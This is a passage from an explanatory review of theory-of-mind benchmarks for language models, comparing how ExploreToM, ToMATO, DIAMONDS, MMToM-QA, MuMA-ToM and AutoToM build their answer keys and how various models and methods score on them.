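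In 2024, Sclar and colleagues ran this search with 18 sets of actions and asked first-order questions about the resulting stories. Across the sets, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% and Llama-3.1 70B's from 0% to 75%. The abstract reports the lowest score for each model.

These figures don't estimate how well either model tracks beliefs in general, because the program selected stories that the model did badly on. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and each story has five questions. If a designer tests it on 50 stories and keeps only the worst one, the model's score on that story will be 40% or less about 95% of the time.

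On a random sample of questions from all the selected stories, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. The sample included second-order questions, which the search had not targeted. GPT-4o did better on stories chosen to be hard for other models, scoring 68% on those chosen for Llama and 74% on those chosen for Mixtral.

Sclar and colleagues also report that the models had trouble with state tracking, which means following where things are. GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of the questions on which characters would disagree, but only 37% of those on which they would all give the same answer. The other two models showed the same pattern. Sclar and colleagues conclude that poor state tracking may be limiting the models' theory of mind.

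Another possible explanation is that the language model tends to answer as if characters are mistaken. Questions with a shared answer are still about what a particular person thinks, so this tendency would produce wrong answers even if the language model could track where everything was. Asking "Where is the model now?" about the same stories would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

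A later generator selects stories by their structure instead of by one model's mistakes. Srishty and colleagues added lies, double bluffs and fourth-order beliefs to the possible actions, and trained a program to choose sequences of actions that score highly for nested and conflicting beliefs. Six small classifiers estimate these scores in under 50 milliseconds per story, while a large language model takes about 14 seconds. However, the classifiers learned from a Llama model's ratings, so the measure of difficulty still depends on a language model.

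### What training changes, and later scores

The generated stories can also serve as training data. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 79,700 questions with their answers. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with beliefs nested up to the fourth order. On FANToM it scored 0.2%, compared with 0.3% before training. Sclar and colleagues suggest this is because FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training examples had at most 300.

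Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, later tested language models on a fixed set of 1,066 ExploreToM questions. They asked the questions about both the program's bare list of actions and a version that a language model had rewritten as a natural story. They also trained five small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions, including 1,200 from ExploreToM.

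| Model | Bare actions | Rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, untrained | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, trained | 90–96 | 70–78 |

GPT-4o's 67.4% is far above 9% but only seven points above a tiny untrained model, which suggests that guessing could account for much of the score on this set. Lu and colleagues found the yes/no answers so lopsided that they left those questions out of the training.

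The trained models lost about 20 points when the wording changed, so part of what they had learned depended on the bare style of the training stories. But rewriting also makes the answer key less reliable. When Sclar and colleagues repeated their human check on rewritten stories, agreement with the key fell from 99% to 89%, so even a perfect reader might lose around ten points.

Rewriting had the opposite effect in Sclar and colleagues' own test, where it raised Llama's accuracy by 12 points. They say the rewriting sometimes spelled out what a character knew. Selection may also have contributed, because the program picked each story for the failures it caused in its original wording, and any change to the wording would make some of those failures disappear. No ExploreToM scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026.

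### Thoughts written before each line

ExploreToM's questions are about beliefs and knowledge. In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) also wanted to cover intentions, desires and emotions, which a simple rule about who was in the room can't determine. They had two copies of Llama-3 70B play characters in a conversation, giving each a scenario, a private goal and a personality, such as "disagreeable" or "neurotic".

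Each model writes a thought in brackets, then a line of dialogue based on it. The prompt supplies the first words of each thought. One character's thoughts might begin "I feel" and the other's "I think that he feels", which makes the second character's thoughts second-order. A program removes the thoughts before passing the line to the other model, so neither character sees the other's thoughts.

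The question is what the character was thinking when they said a particular line, and the correct answer is the hidden thought. The three wrong options are the same character's thoughts from other points in the conversation. This makes them similar in style to the correct answer, whereas wrong options written by hand tend to be shorter.

Shinoda and colleagues also identified false beliefs by comparing what one character felt or wanted with what the other thought they felt or wanted. The benchmark has about 5,400 questions, of which 806 involve such a false belief. The table gives the percentages of first-order, second-order and false-belief questions, in that order, that GPT-4o mini and people answered correctly.

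| Mental state | First-order thought begins | GPT-4o mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | "I think" | 76, 65, 60 | 88, 88, 84 |
| Intention | "I will" | 80, 65, 47 | 97, 94, 78 |
| Desire | "I want" | 82, 76, 72 | 94, 84, 78 |
| Emotion | "I feel" | 77, 72, 72 | 94, 81, 72 |
| Knowledge | "I know" | 73, 70, 59 | 97, 88, 94 |

Each human figure is based on only 32 questions, so one answer changes it by about three points. Over all questions, Shinoda and colleagues report 87.3% for people and 77.9% for the best model, Llama-3.1 70B. The human average counts the false-belief questions as a separate third of the test, but the model average does not. Without that extra weight, people score 90.3%, and the gap is about 12 points instead of nine. Shinoda and colleagues warn that comparing Llama models with others is unfair because a Llama model wrote the conversations.

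### Whether a written thought is a sound answer key

In one conversation, Ethan admits his restaurant is losing money. His friend Liam tells him he can't sort it out alone and offers to look at his finances. Ethan says he doesn't want to be a burden, then accepts. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels at that moment.

| Option, shortened | Key |
|---|---|
| Concerned and keen to help, but a little worried about getting involved | Wrong |
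| Determined and serious, and wanting him to get back on track | Wrong |
| Concerned but annoyed that he didn't come to him sooner | Correct |
| Warm, friendly and happy to help | Wrong |

The third option fits Liam's blunt tone, and Ethan's worry about being a burden suggests that he has noticed it. But the first two also fit what Liam has said. The model playing Ethan wrote all four thoughts at some point in the conversation, and the answer key gives the one it happened to write at this moment, though a person can easily think the same thing at two different moments.

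The case for using the thoughts is that the characters are fictional, and only their author can say what they think. The model also writes the thought first and bases the line on it, so the thought has some influence on what a reader sees. Real speakers might not report their thoughts any more accurately. Shinoda and colleagues give this as one reason not to collect such reports from people, citing Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review of how inaccurately people describe their own mental processes. The same doubt applies to the model, though, since its line may not follow from the thought it wrote.

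A benchmark needs thoughts that a careful reader can recover from the conversation. Three crowd workers checked each of 11,200 candidate questions. For 91.7% of the questions, a majority of the workers judged the marked answer to be the only correct one. GPT-4o mini also checked the questions, and Shinoda and colleagues kept only those that passed both checks.

More than half of the candidates did not make it into the benchmark. People had approved nearly all of them, so GPT-4o mini must have rejected several thousand that people accepted. This could favour GPT-4o mini and similar models, because the only questions left are those where it agreed with the answer key.

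Approving an answer is also easier than finding it. GPT-4o mini scored only 73.5% on questions it had approved. People's 90% score when they had to choose an answer is therefore better evidence for the answer key than the 91.7% approval rate. Readers usually work out the thought, but about one answer in ten differs from the key.

The false-belief labels are less reliable. Annotators judged that one character had misread the other in 51% of 200 sampled cases. When Shinoda and colleagues let the characters see each other's thoughts, goals and personalities, the figure was still 30.5%. Characters who can see each other's thoughts should rarely misread them, so some of these "false beliefs" may only be mismatches between two sentences that the models wrote separately.

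### Newer scores on ToMATO

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning. On ToMATO, the reasoning models did worse in every pairing.

| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 82.2 (GPT-4o) | 81.7 (o3), 79.2 (o4-mini) |
| DeepSeek | 78.2 (V3) | 74.9 (R1) |
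| Qwen3 32B | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.5 | 64.8 |

The half-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is small enough to be chance, but the gaps for DeepSeek and the smaller Qwen model are too large to be chance. Several reasoning models did well on FANToM, whose all-correct metric gives higher scores to models that answer consistently, but ToMATO scores each question separately.

Part of the difference may come from the test settings. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and a reasoning model that reaches the limit may never state its choice. On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut it off. The pattern was weaker on ToMATO. There, stopping Qwen3 32B's reasoning after 1,000 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 71.4% to 72.8%.

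Chung and colleagues published the newest scores in October 2026. Using 1,396 of the questions, they report 83.6% for Jev, the model that selects options without writing text, and 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Their 81.6% for GPT-3.5 is hard to believe, because Shinoda and colleagues measured 55.8% for it, even though the two papers' scores for GPT-4o mini are within two points of each other.

Jev's results also give some support to the answer key. Jev assigned its chosen option a probability of at least 90% on about 47% of the questions, and its choice differed from the key on only 1.8% of those. If a random 10% of the key's answers were wrong, that figure should have been closer to 10%. The doubtful answers are probably concentrated among the questions where Jev was less confident.

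### Meetings about changing numbers

Conversations about numbers can also have definite answers. *DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of 584 group discussions of budgets, plans and similar matters. Each discussion has four to seven participants, who change some of the figures while other participants are out of the room.

The pattern of exits and updates comes from a Markov process, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The state includes who is present, who has already given an update and how often each person has left. The program picks someone to leave, then someone to announce a change, then someone to leave or return, and so on. A language model writes the figures and the changes, a program puts them into the template, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the resulting script into a conversation.

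In the published example, four students plan their science-fair projects. They first announce costs of $215 for Alex, $261 for Bella, $285 for Chen and $254 for Diana, a total of $1,015. All four hear these figures, but not all hear the later changes.

| Change | Effect on total | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex adds five handouts | +$10 | Alex, Bella, Diana |
| Chen adds two motors | +$40 | Alex, Bella, Chen |
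| Bella adds a set of safety equipment | +$30 | Alex, Bella, Chen |
| Diana drops two posters | −$10 | Alex, Bella, Diana |

The true total is now $1,085, and Alex and Bella know it. Diana missed two increases, so her total is 1,015 + 10 − 10 = $1,015. Chen also missed two changes, but they cancel out, so Chen's total is 1,015 + 40 + 30 = $1,085. A model can therefore give the right answer for Chen without tracking Chen's absence, and for Diana by ignoring every change.

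The scoring rule can hide the same mistake. Ghosh and colleagues accept any answer within 2% of the correct one to allow for rounding. If someone had missed only Alex's handouts, that person's total would be $1,075. A model that didn't notice the absence and answered $1,085 would be less than 1% off and would still get the point. A designer can prevent this by making each change larger than the tolerance and checking that the changes a person misses don't add up to zero.

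This answer is simple arithmetic, but no program calculates it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solve the problem from the script, and Ghosh and colleagues keep the item if the two answers match, either immediately or after each model receives the other's solution. Graduate students judged 91.1% of a sample of 66 items valid. If the language model listed its figures in a fixed format, ordinary code could do the sums, which would remove one source of error.

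The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Questions of fact are about the true total, and the questions in the other columns are about the total as one participant would understand it.

| Model | Question of fact | One participant, all | Participant has the right figures | Participant missed a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 55.1 | 78.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 21.0 |
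| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.2 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 50.0 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Judging by these figures, a participant had missed a change in about 46% of the participant questions. A calculator that made no mistakes but ignored all absences would score about 54% on these questions, almost the same as Claude. Claude took some absences into account, since it got 28.1% of the false-belief questions right, but its errors on the other participant questions cancelled out this gain.

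GPT-4o also scored 19 points lower when asked about a participant who had heard everything, although the correct answer was the same as for the factual question. It may have treated a question about one person's view as a sign that the person had missed something, much as it did with Sarah and the cabinet.

Claude and GPT-4o had an advantage over the Llama models because they produced the answer key, and Ghosh and colleagues discarded the problems on which the two kept disagreeing. There is no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would get these sums right without taking notes. All five models date from 2024, and no newer scores appear to be available.

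### Choosing between a certain key and natural language

ExploreToM's bare stories have the most reliable answer key of the three, but they read like a log of movements, with lines such as "Amelia left the equipment storage room." The answers become less certain when a language model writes the text. People agreed with the key 89% of the time on ExploreToM's rewritten stories, people scored about 90% on ToMATO, and annotators accepted about 91% of the DIAMONDs items. These are different measures, but they all suggest that roughly one answer in ten is open to dispute. If one model scores 88% and another 93%, the second may only be agreeing more often with the key's mistakes.

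For questions about who knows what, a designer can keep most of both advantages. A program fixes the answers, a language model rewrites the story, and people answer the questions from the rewritten version without seeing the answer key. If their answers differ from the program's, the story goes back for another rewrite. This takes more work than an automatic check, but it catches sentences that accidentally reveal a secret or leave out who was watching.

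A list of movements doesn't determine the answer to a question about feelings or motives. In the lunch scene, a model playing Dave might write that he wants to protect Karin and then have him say "Oh, Karin, surely". On another run, it might write that he wants to mock her and give him the same line. The designer can discard the item if readers can't tell which motive was behind the line, but the test then loses the kind of remark that people find hardest to interpret.

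## Synthetic household video with one or two people

A program like ExploreToM's can determine every correct answer by tracking who saw each move, but it produces only text. A household simulator can keep the same record and also show the scene. One such simulator is VirtualHome, where human-like figures walk around furnished apartments, open cupboards and carry objects. Two benchmarks use it. In MMToM-QA, one person searches a home for something. In MuMA-ToM, two people talk and move things, and one of them may be trying to help or hinder the other.

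### From a sampled goal to a video with an answer

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates each video by sampling an apartment, a layout of objects and a goal for the person, such as getting a bottle of wine. The program stores the person's belief as a probability for each place where an object might be. The person can see everything in the current room except what is inside closed containers. If the wine is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, each has a probability of 25%. Once the person opens one and finds no wine, the probability for each of the other three rises to 33%.

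A planner uses these probabilities to choose actions that lead efficiently to the goal, and the simulator renders the actions as video. It also saves every action, the position of every object and the person's belief at each step.

The saved goal would make a poor answer key by itself, because a viewer can't always infer it from what the person has done so far. PHASE has this problem and can mark a viewer wrong for naming another plausible goal. Jin and colleagues avoid it with an "ideal observer", a program that begins with every possible pair of goal and belief. It drops beliefs that contradict what the person has seen, then runs the planner for each remaining pair and drops the pair if the simulated actions differ from the real ones. (The paper has "consistent" here, evidently a slip for "inconsistent".) Each question offers one hypothesis that survived and one that didn't, so the correct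 answer is the one the evidence supports, even if the person's real goal was something else.

### Seven kinds of question about one person's search

MMToM-QA has 134 videos and 600 questions, half about what a person believes and half about what the person wants. The belief questions also name a goal for the person.

| Question type | What the person does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Is about to open a container that holds the object | Thinks it is inside |
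| False belief | Is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object | Thinks it is inside |
| Belief over time | Passed a container earlier, is still searching and hasn't gone back to it | Thinks it isn't inside |
| Goal, true belief | Ignored one object and walks towards a container holding another | Wants the object in the container |
| Goal, false belief | Walks towards a container holding an object that, the question states, the person thinks isn't there | Wants a different object |
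| Goal, updated belief | Opens a container and closes it without taking anything | Wants something not yet seen |
| Goal, future actions | Walks towards a nearby container on the way to a farther one | Wants the object in the farther one |

Here is one complete item about an updated belief, with the wording condensed:

- **Bedroom:** The cabinet holds a condiment bottle, an apple, a plate and two wine glasses. Three books are on the sofa.
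- **Bathroom and living room:** The bathroom cabinet is empty. The living room has a desk, and a sofa with a book on it.
- **Kitchen cabinets:** The first of eight holds a bag of chips, the third a wine glass and a dish bowl, and the seventh two plates. The rest are empty.
- **Rest of the kitchen:** There is a cupcake in the oven, a plate and a dish bowl in the fridge, a condiment bottle and a salmon in the microwave, and a water glass in the dishwasher. An apple, a bottle of wine, a plate and a water glass are on the table. There is also a sofa.
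- **Actions:** Mary walks from the living room to the kitchen. She opens and closes the second cabinet, the fourth cabinet, the dishwasher, the sixth cabinet, the seventh and finally the first.
- **Question:** Is it more likely that Mary has been trying to get a bag of chips or a condiment bottle?

The answer is the condiment bottle. If Mary had wanted chips, she would have taken them from the first cabinet. She hasn't yet looked in the microwave or the bedroom cabinet, where the condiment bottles are.

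The wording of the belief questions is slightly flawed. Someone who opens the fifth of eight cupboards in search of a cupcake may think there is only a modest chance of finding one there, but the only options are that the person "thinks that there is" a cupcake inside or thinks that there isn't. People still choose the official answer about 96% of the time, so they evidently read it as "thinks there might be one".

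Only some of the belief questions meet Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging requirement. In a false-belief item, the test-taker learns from the text that the cupboard contains no cupcake and has to set that knowledge aside. In a true-belief item, the test-taker and the person believe the same thing, so reporting what is in the cupboard gives the right answer.

### What the video and the text each add

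Jin and colleagues test people and models with video and text, text only, and video only. The text describes the contents of the apartment, including closed containers, and summarises the person's actions. The video shows the person's route and what they pass.

In one item that requires both the text and the video, Emily searches the kitchen cabinets, and the question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass. According to the text, the only cupcake in the kitchen is in the microwave. The video shows Emily walking past a wine glass on a table without picking it up, which rules out the wine glass.

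For the human baseline, 180 people answered a sample of 120 questions, with five people per question in each condition. The model scores below are from 2023 and early 2024 and are only of historical interest. BIP-ALM is Jin and colleagues' own method.

| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
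| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

People lost about 10 points without the video and 24 without the text. Much of the information needed to answer is therefore in the text, and a high score with both inputs doesn't show that a model used the video. A reader can solve Mary's item, for example, without watching the video.

GPT-4V's overall score of 44% looks like guessing, but the scores by question type show otherwise. These are for video and text together:

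| Question type | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| False belief | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Belief over time | 100 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
| Goal, true belief | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Goal, false belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
| Goal, updated belief | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Goal, future actions | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-4V did well when the object was in the cupboard and badly when it wasn't, which is what would happen if it reported the cupboard's contents instead of the person's belief. It answered three out of 75 questions like Mary's correctly. Jin and colleagues suggest that it assumed the person's goal must be one of the objects in the container they opened.

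Giving GPT-4 two solved examples in the text-only condition raised its total score from 48.0% to 66.2%. With the examples, it correctly answered every question about a goal with a false belief but missed every question about an updated belief, so the examples seem to have changed which simple rule it followed.

The video-only scores also reflect how little of the video the models received. GPT-4V got eight frames from each clip, out of an average of about 1,900, while people watched the whole clip.

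### A language model as the judge of each action

BIP-ALM uses inverse planning, as SIMPLE does for PHASE, but with a language model instead of a simulation of every possible movement. The language model estimates how probable each observed action would be if a given hypothesis were true.

The method first turns the video and text into short statements such as "the apple is in the fridge" and "walks towards the kitchen". It then gives the language model a goal, the state of the apartment and a list of places where the person thinks the object could be. From the model's output, it takes the probability of the person's actual next action. It represents the belief that there is no water glass in the microwave by removing the microwave from the list.

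In one published example, Karen opens an oven containing a cupcake and a plate, then closes it. The question is whether she wants a salmon or a plate. The calculation below uses invented probabilities and starts with the two goals equally likely.

| Action | If she wants a salmon | If she wants a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the oven | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Closes it without taking anything | 0.60 | 0.05 |
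| Both actions | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |

After the first action, the plate is more likely, at 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) = 71%. After the second, the salmon is more likely, at 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.025) = 83%. BIP-ALM's actual figures for Karen were much closer together. It calculated that her actions were 1.32 times as likely if she wanted the salmon, a probability of 57%. The benchmark gives the same credit for 57% as for 99%, so the accuracy scores don't show how confident the method was.

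Jin and colleagues trained the language model on 20,000 examples of actions from 1,000 other simulated videos. This raised the score with LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) from 59.7% to 76.7%. Even the version without this training beat GPT-4V, so splitting the problem into one judgement per action helped on its own.

However, BIP-ALM had two advantages over GPT-4V. It received the simulator's exact outlines of objects and the person's exact posture, so it didn't have to recognise anything in the images. It also approximates the procedure that produced the answer key. That procedure infers goals by running the planner, and BIP-ALM uses a language model trained on the same planner's behaviour. Its success on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that it would understand real people, although people scored 93%, so the key largely agrees with human judgement.

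### Scores with newer and larger models

Reasoning models from early 2025 did better than GPT-4 on the text-only version but still fell well short of people. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4 and 82.5% for people. The gain came largely from questions about false and updated beliefs, which GPT-4 had got systematically wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did no better than guessing on these questions, but its scores of 50% on false beliefs and 45% on updated beliefs were well above GPT-4's 12% and 3%.

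Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a larger language model is a better judge of actions. Without special training, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 65.2%, 66.6% and 69.4% in this role. Training the smallest model on simulated behaviour raised its score to 75.7%, a larger gain than the one from a fiftyfold increase in size.

To combine the two without training the largest model, they correct its estimates with a pair of small models, one trained and one not:

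corrected probability ∝ large model's probability × trained small model's probability / untrained small model's probability

If the large model gives "closes the oven" a probability of 0.30, and training has raised the small model's estimate from 0.20 to 0.40, the method doubles the large model's figure to 0.60, then rescales the probabilities of all possible actions to sum to 1. With this correction, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% on video and text and 77.8% on text only. It scored between 79.7% and 80.5% when the setting changed from an apartment to a medieval castle, a spaceship or another unfamiliar place.

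### What models do without text

Newer work has concentrated on the video-only condition, which people found hardest. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a small open-weight vision-language model, on eight frames of each MMToM-QA video, with no description of the apartment. It then tested the same model with VisionToM, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers.

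VisionToM compares the model's activity on correct and incorrect answers, and on clean and deliberately corrupted video. It finds the attention heads (parts of the network that control which inputs the model draws on) where these differences are clearest. It then shifts the activity of those heads in the direction associated with correct answers and clean video, without retraining the model. The figures below for people and BIP-ALM are from 2024.

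| Video only | Belief | Goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.3 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with VisionToM | 70.7 | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 64.0 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.0 | 29.3 | 38.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

VisionToM added 28 points and brought the small model close to people, but many of those points could come from undoing a bias towards the wrong option. Each question has two options, so a model that scores 29.3% on goal questions would score 70.7% if it reversed every answer, which is better than VisionToM's 62.0%. This explanation assumes that the model always picked one of the two options, and it doesn't account for the rise on belief questions, where reversing every answer would give only 53%.

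VisionToM also requires correct and incorrect answers for training, whereas Jin and colleagues' rules exclude example questions. Liu and colleagues report using the benchmark's training videos, which come without questions, and it isn't clear where the answers came from. With adjustments learned on EgoToM, a set of real videos from wearable cameras, VisionToM scored 64.3% on MMToM-QA's belief questions without further training. This is some evidence that the adjustments don't depend only on quirks of the simulator.

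Most of Liu and colleagues' tests use EgoToM, where several models nearly matched people on goals but not on beliefs or next actions. People scored 88% on goals, 72% on beliefs and 78% on next actions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86%, 47% and 40%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 51% on beliefs and 56% on next actions. EgoToM's goals are probably easier to infer than MMToM-QA's because they often follow from a visible activity, such as painting playground equipment, whereas the goal in MMToM-QA is an object the person hasn't found yet.

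### Two people who help, hinder or ignore each other

When a video has two people, one can deceive the other. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) used VirtualHome to generate 225 two-person interactions for *MuMA-ToM*, with 900 three-option questions. The program gives each person a goal, such as finding or moving an object, and a starting belief that may be true, false or undecided. It also samples whether a person will help the other, hinder them or act independently.

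In 150 of the interactions, the two people talk. If they are in the same room and one is unsure where an object is, that person asks the other. A helpful partner gives the location they believe is right, and a hindering partner gives one they believe is wrong. In the other 75, nobody speaks, and both people want the same object but in different places, so one may undo what the other has done.

The videos last about 36 seconds and the texts are short, because Shi and colleagues wanted to test theory of mind rather than the ability to find a detail in a long document. They also split the information between video and text. The text may contain the conversation while the video shows what happened afterwards, or each may cover a different half of the events. They did this to avoid the overlap between video and text in MMToM-QA, but they report no text-only or video-only scores that would show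 whether they succeeded.

### Sabotage and honest mistakes

In one item, Kevin asks where the magazine is, and Jessica replies that she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows Kevin looking there and finding no magazine. Jessica may have lied or been mistaken. A true statement is just as ambiguous, because a speaker with a false belief could send Kevin to the right place while trying to mislead him.

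| Is the magazine in the cabinet? | Jessica is helping | Jessica is hindering |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | She believes it is there and is right | She believes it isn't there and helps by accident |
| No | She believes it is there and is wrong (honest mistake) | She believes it isn't there and is right (sabotage) |

What Jessica says and what Kevin finds narrow the possibilities to one row. To choose a column, an observer needs evidence about what Jessica knew or wanted. If she had opened the cabinet a minute earlier and seen it was empty, her answer would almost certainly be a lie. If she had been out of the apartment since someone moved the magazine, a mistake would be more likely.

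MuMA-ToM usually supplies the missing piece in the question. Here it asks the test-taker to assume that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so the answer is that she was trying to stop Kevin from finding the magazine. The three types of question each leave a different piece to infer:

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mary tells John the beer is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If she was trying to hinder him, where is she least likely to have believed it was? | On the coffee table |
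| Social goal | Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet that she knows has no magazine in it. Was she helping, hindering or indifferent? | Hindering |
| Belief about a goal | David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. What did she think he wanted, and was she helping or hindering? | She thought he wanted it on the coffee table and was helping |

Telling the test-taker to assume that Jessica knew, or that she didn't, makes the answer definite. But it also removes much of the work of catching a liar, because in real life people have to judge for themselves what she knew. With the assumption given, the test-taker only has to see whether Kevin finds the magazine.

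The options sometimes reveal the answer too. In Sarah's item, they mention that she moved the book to the coffee table. One wrong option is that she thought David had put the book where he wanted it and moved it to help him. The other is that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it there to hinder him. Both are contradictory, so a careful reader could choose the right answer without the video. In the social-goal questions, Shi and colleagues balance the correct answers between helping and hindering. If "indifferent" is never correct, a test-taker who notices this can guess correctly 50% of the time instead of 33%.

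### People, models and LIMP on MuMA-ToM

Eighteen people answered 90 of the questions, and each question received three answers. The models in this table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. LIMP is Shi and colleagues' own method.

| | All | Belief | Social goal | Belief about a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
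| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 33.9 | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

LLaVA nearly matched people on belief questions but did no better than guessing on the other two types. Shi and colleagues found that most models could answer belief questions when the question assumed that the speaker was helping, but did poorly when it assumed that the speaker was hindering. In one item, Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that she knows contains no beer. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that she was helping, because she had answered his question and had not tried to stop him.

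Poor vision caused other errors. In a similar item, Gemini could not detect whether Michael had found a carrot, so it could not determine whether the directions he received were false. But better vision would not have been enough, because GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions.

LIMP extends BIP-ALM to two people in three steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro watches the video and lists the actions. If it can't identify an object, it writes that the person "grabs some object", and GPT-4o works out from the text what the object must be. This raised the accuracy of the action list from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o also works backwards from the actions to where things were at the start.
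2. GPT-4o turns each answer option into a full hypothesis about one person's belief, social goal and belief about the other's goal.
3. GPT-4o judges whether each action and remark is likely or unlikely under each hypothesis. LIMP multiplies the probabilities it gives to "likely" and picks the option with the highest product.

Suppose a woman puts a potato in the fridge, walks to the table and tells her partner that there is a potato in the fridge. GPT-4o might give the walk a 0.9 probability of being "likely" whether she is helping or hindering, and the true remark 0.95 if she is helping and 0.05 if she is hindering (these figures are invented). The products are 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for helping and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for hindering, so LIMP would choose helping. The walk doesn't affect the choice because it is equally likely under both hypotheses.

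LIMP uses GPT-4o's confidence that an action is "likely", whereas BIP-ALM uses the probability of the action itself. GPT-4o could call five different actions "likely" with 90% confidence, although the woman can take only one of them. These confidence figures are enough to rank the options, but LIMP's final percentages don't measure how likely a hypothesis is.

Shi and colleagues argue that the method works because a language model can judge how a liar would behave more easily than it can spot a lie. Without the third step, LIMP's score fell from 76.6% to 55.3%. It fell to 33.0%, the level of guessing, when a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o as the judge. Errors in the first step can also lead to wrong answers. In one case, Gemini reported that Michael took wine from a cabinet he had only opened, and LIMP concluded that the woman who misled him had been helping.

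### A method that chooses what to model

In both BIP-ALM and LIMP, a researcher decides in advance which mental states matter. For instance, every LIMP hypothesis includes a social goal, but no BIP-ALM hypothesis does. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model make this choice for each question.

AutoToM starts with the latest event and as few mental states as possible. If the answer is still uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as the person's goal, or looks at an earlier event. It scores each version by its uncertainty (entropy) plus a small penalty for each mental state, and lower totals are better. In one example from BigToM, a monkey damages a florist's roses, and the question is whether the florist knows. A version that includes only what she saw and believes leaves the two answers at 50% each, the greatest possible uncertainty. AutoToM then adds her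 goal and her action. She keeps arranging the roses for a customer, which suggests she thinks they are still fresh.

The next table gives AutoToM's scores on both household benchmarks, along with those of language models available in early 2025. All of these systems received a text that combined the written material with information extracted from the videos, not the videos themselves.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
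|---|---|---|
| AutoToM (using GPT-4o) | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.8 | 55.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33.3 |

GPT-4o's 63.6% on MuMA-ToM is 13 points above Shi and colleagues' figure, which shows how much the form of the input matters. AutoToM scored slightly higher when Zhang, Jin and colleagues specified which mental states it should use, reaching 79.8% on MMToM-QA and 84.0% on MuMA-ToM. The gap between AutoToM and plain GPT-4o suggests that GPT-4o could judge individual actions but didn't reliably combine those judgements by itself. Models trained to reason at length might close some of that gap, but this comparison doesn't include any. The newest models tested on either household benchmark here are from early 2025, so current models could do much better.

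### What the household scenes leave out

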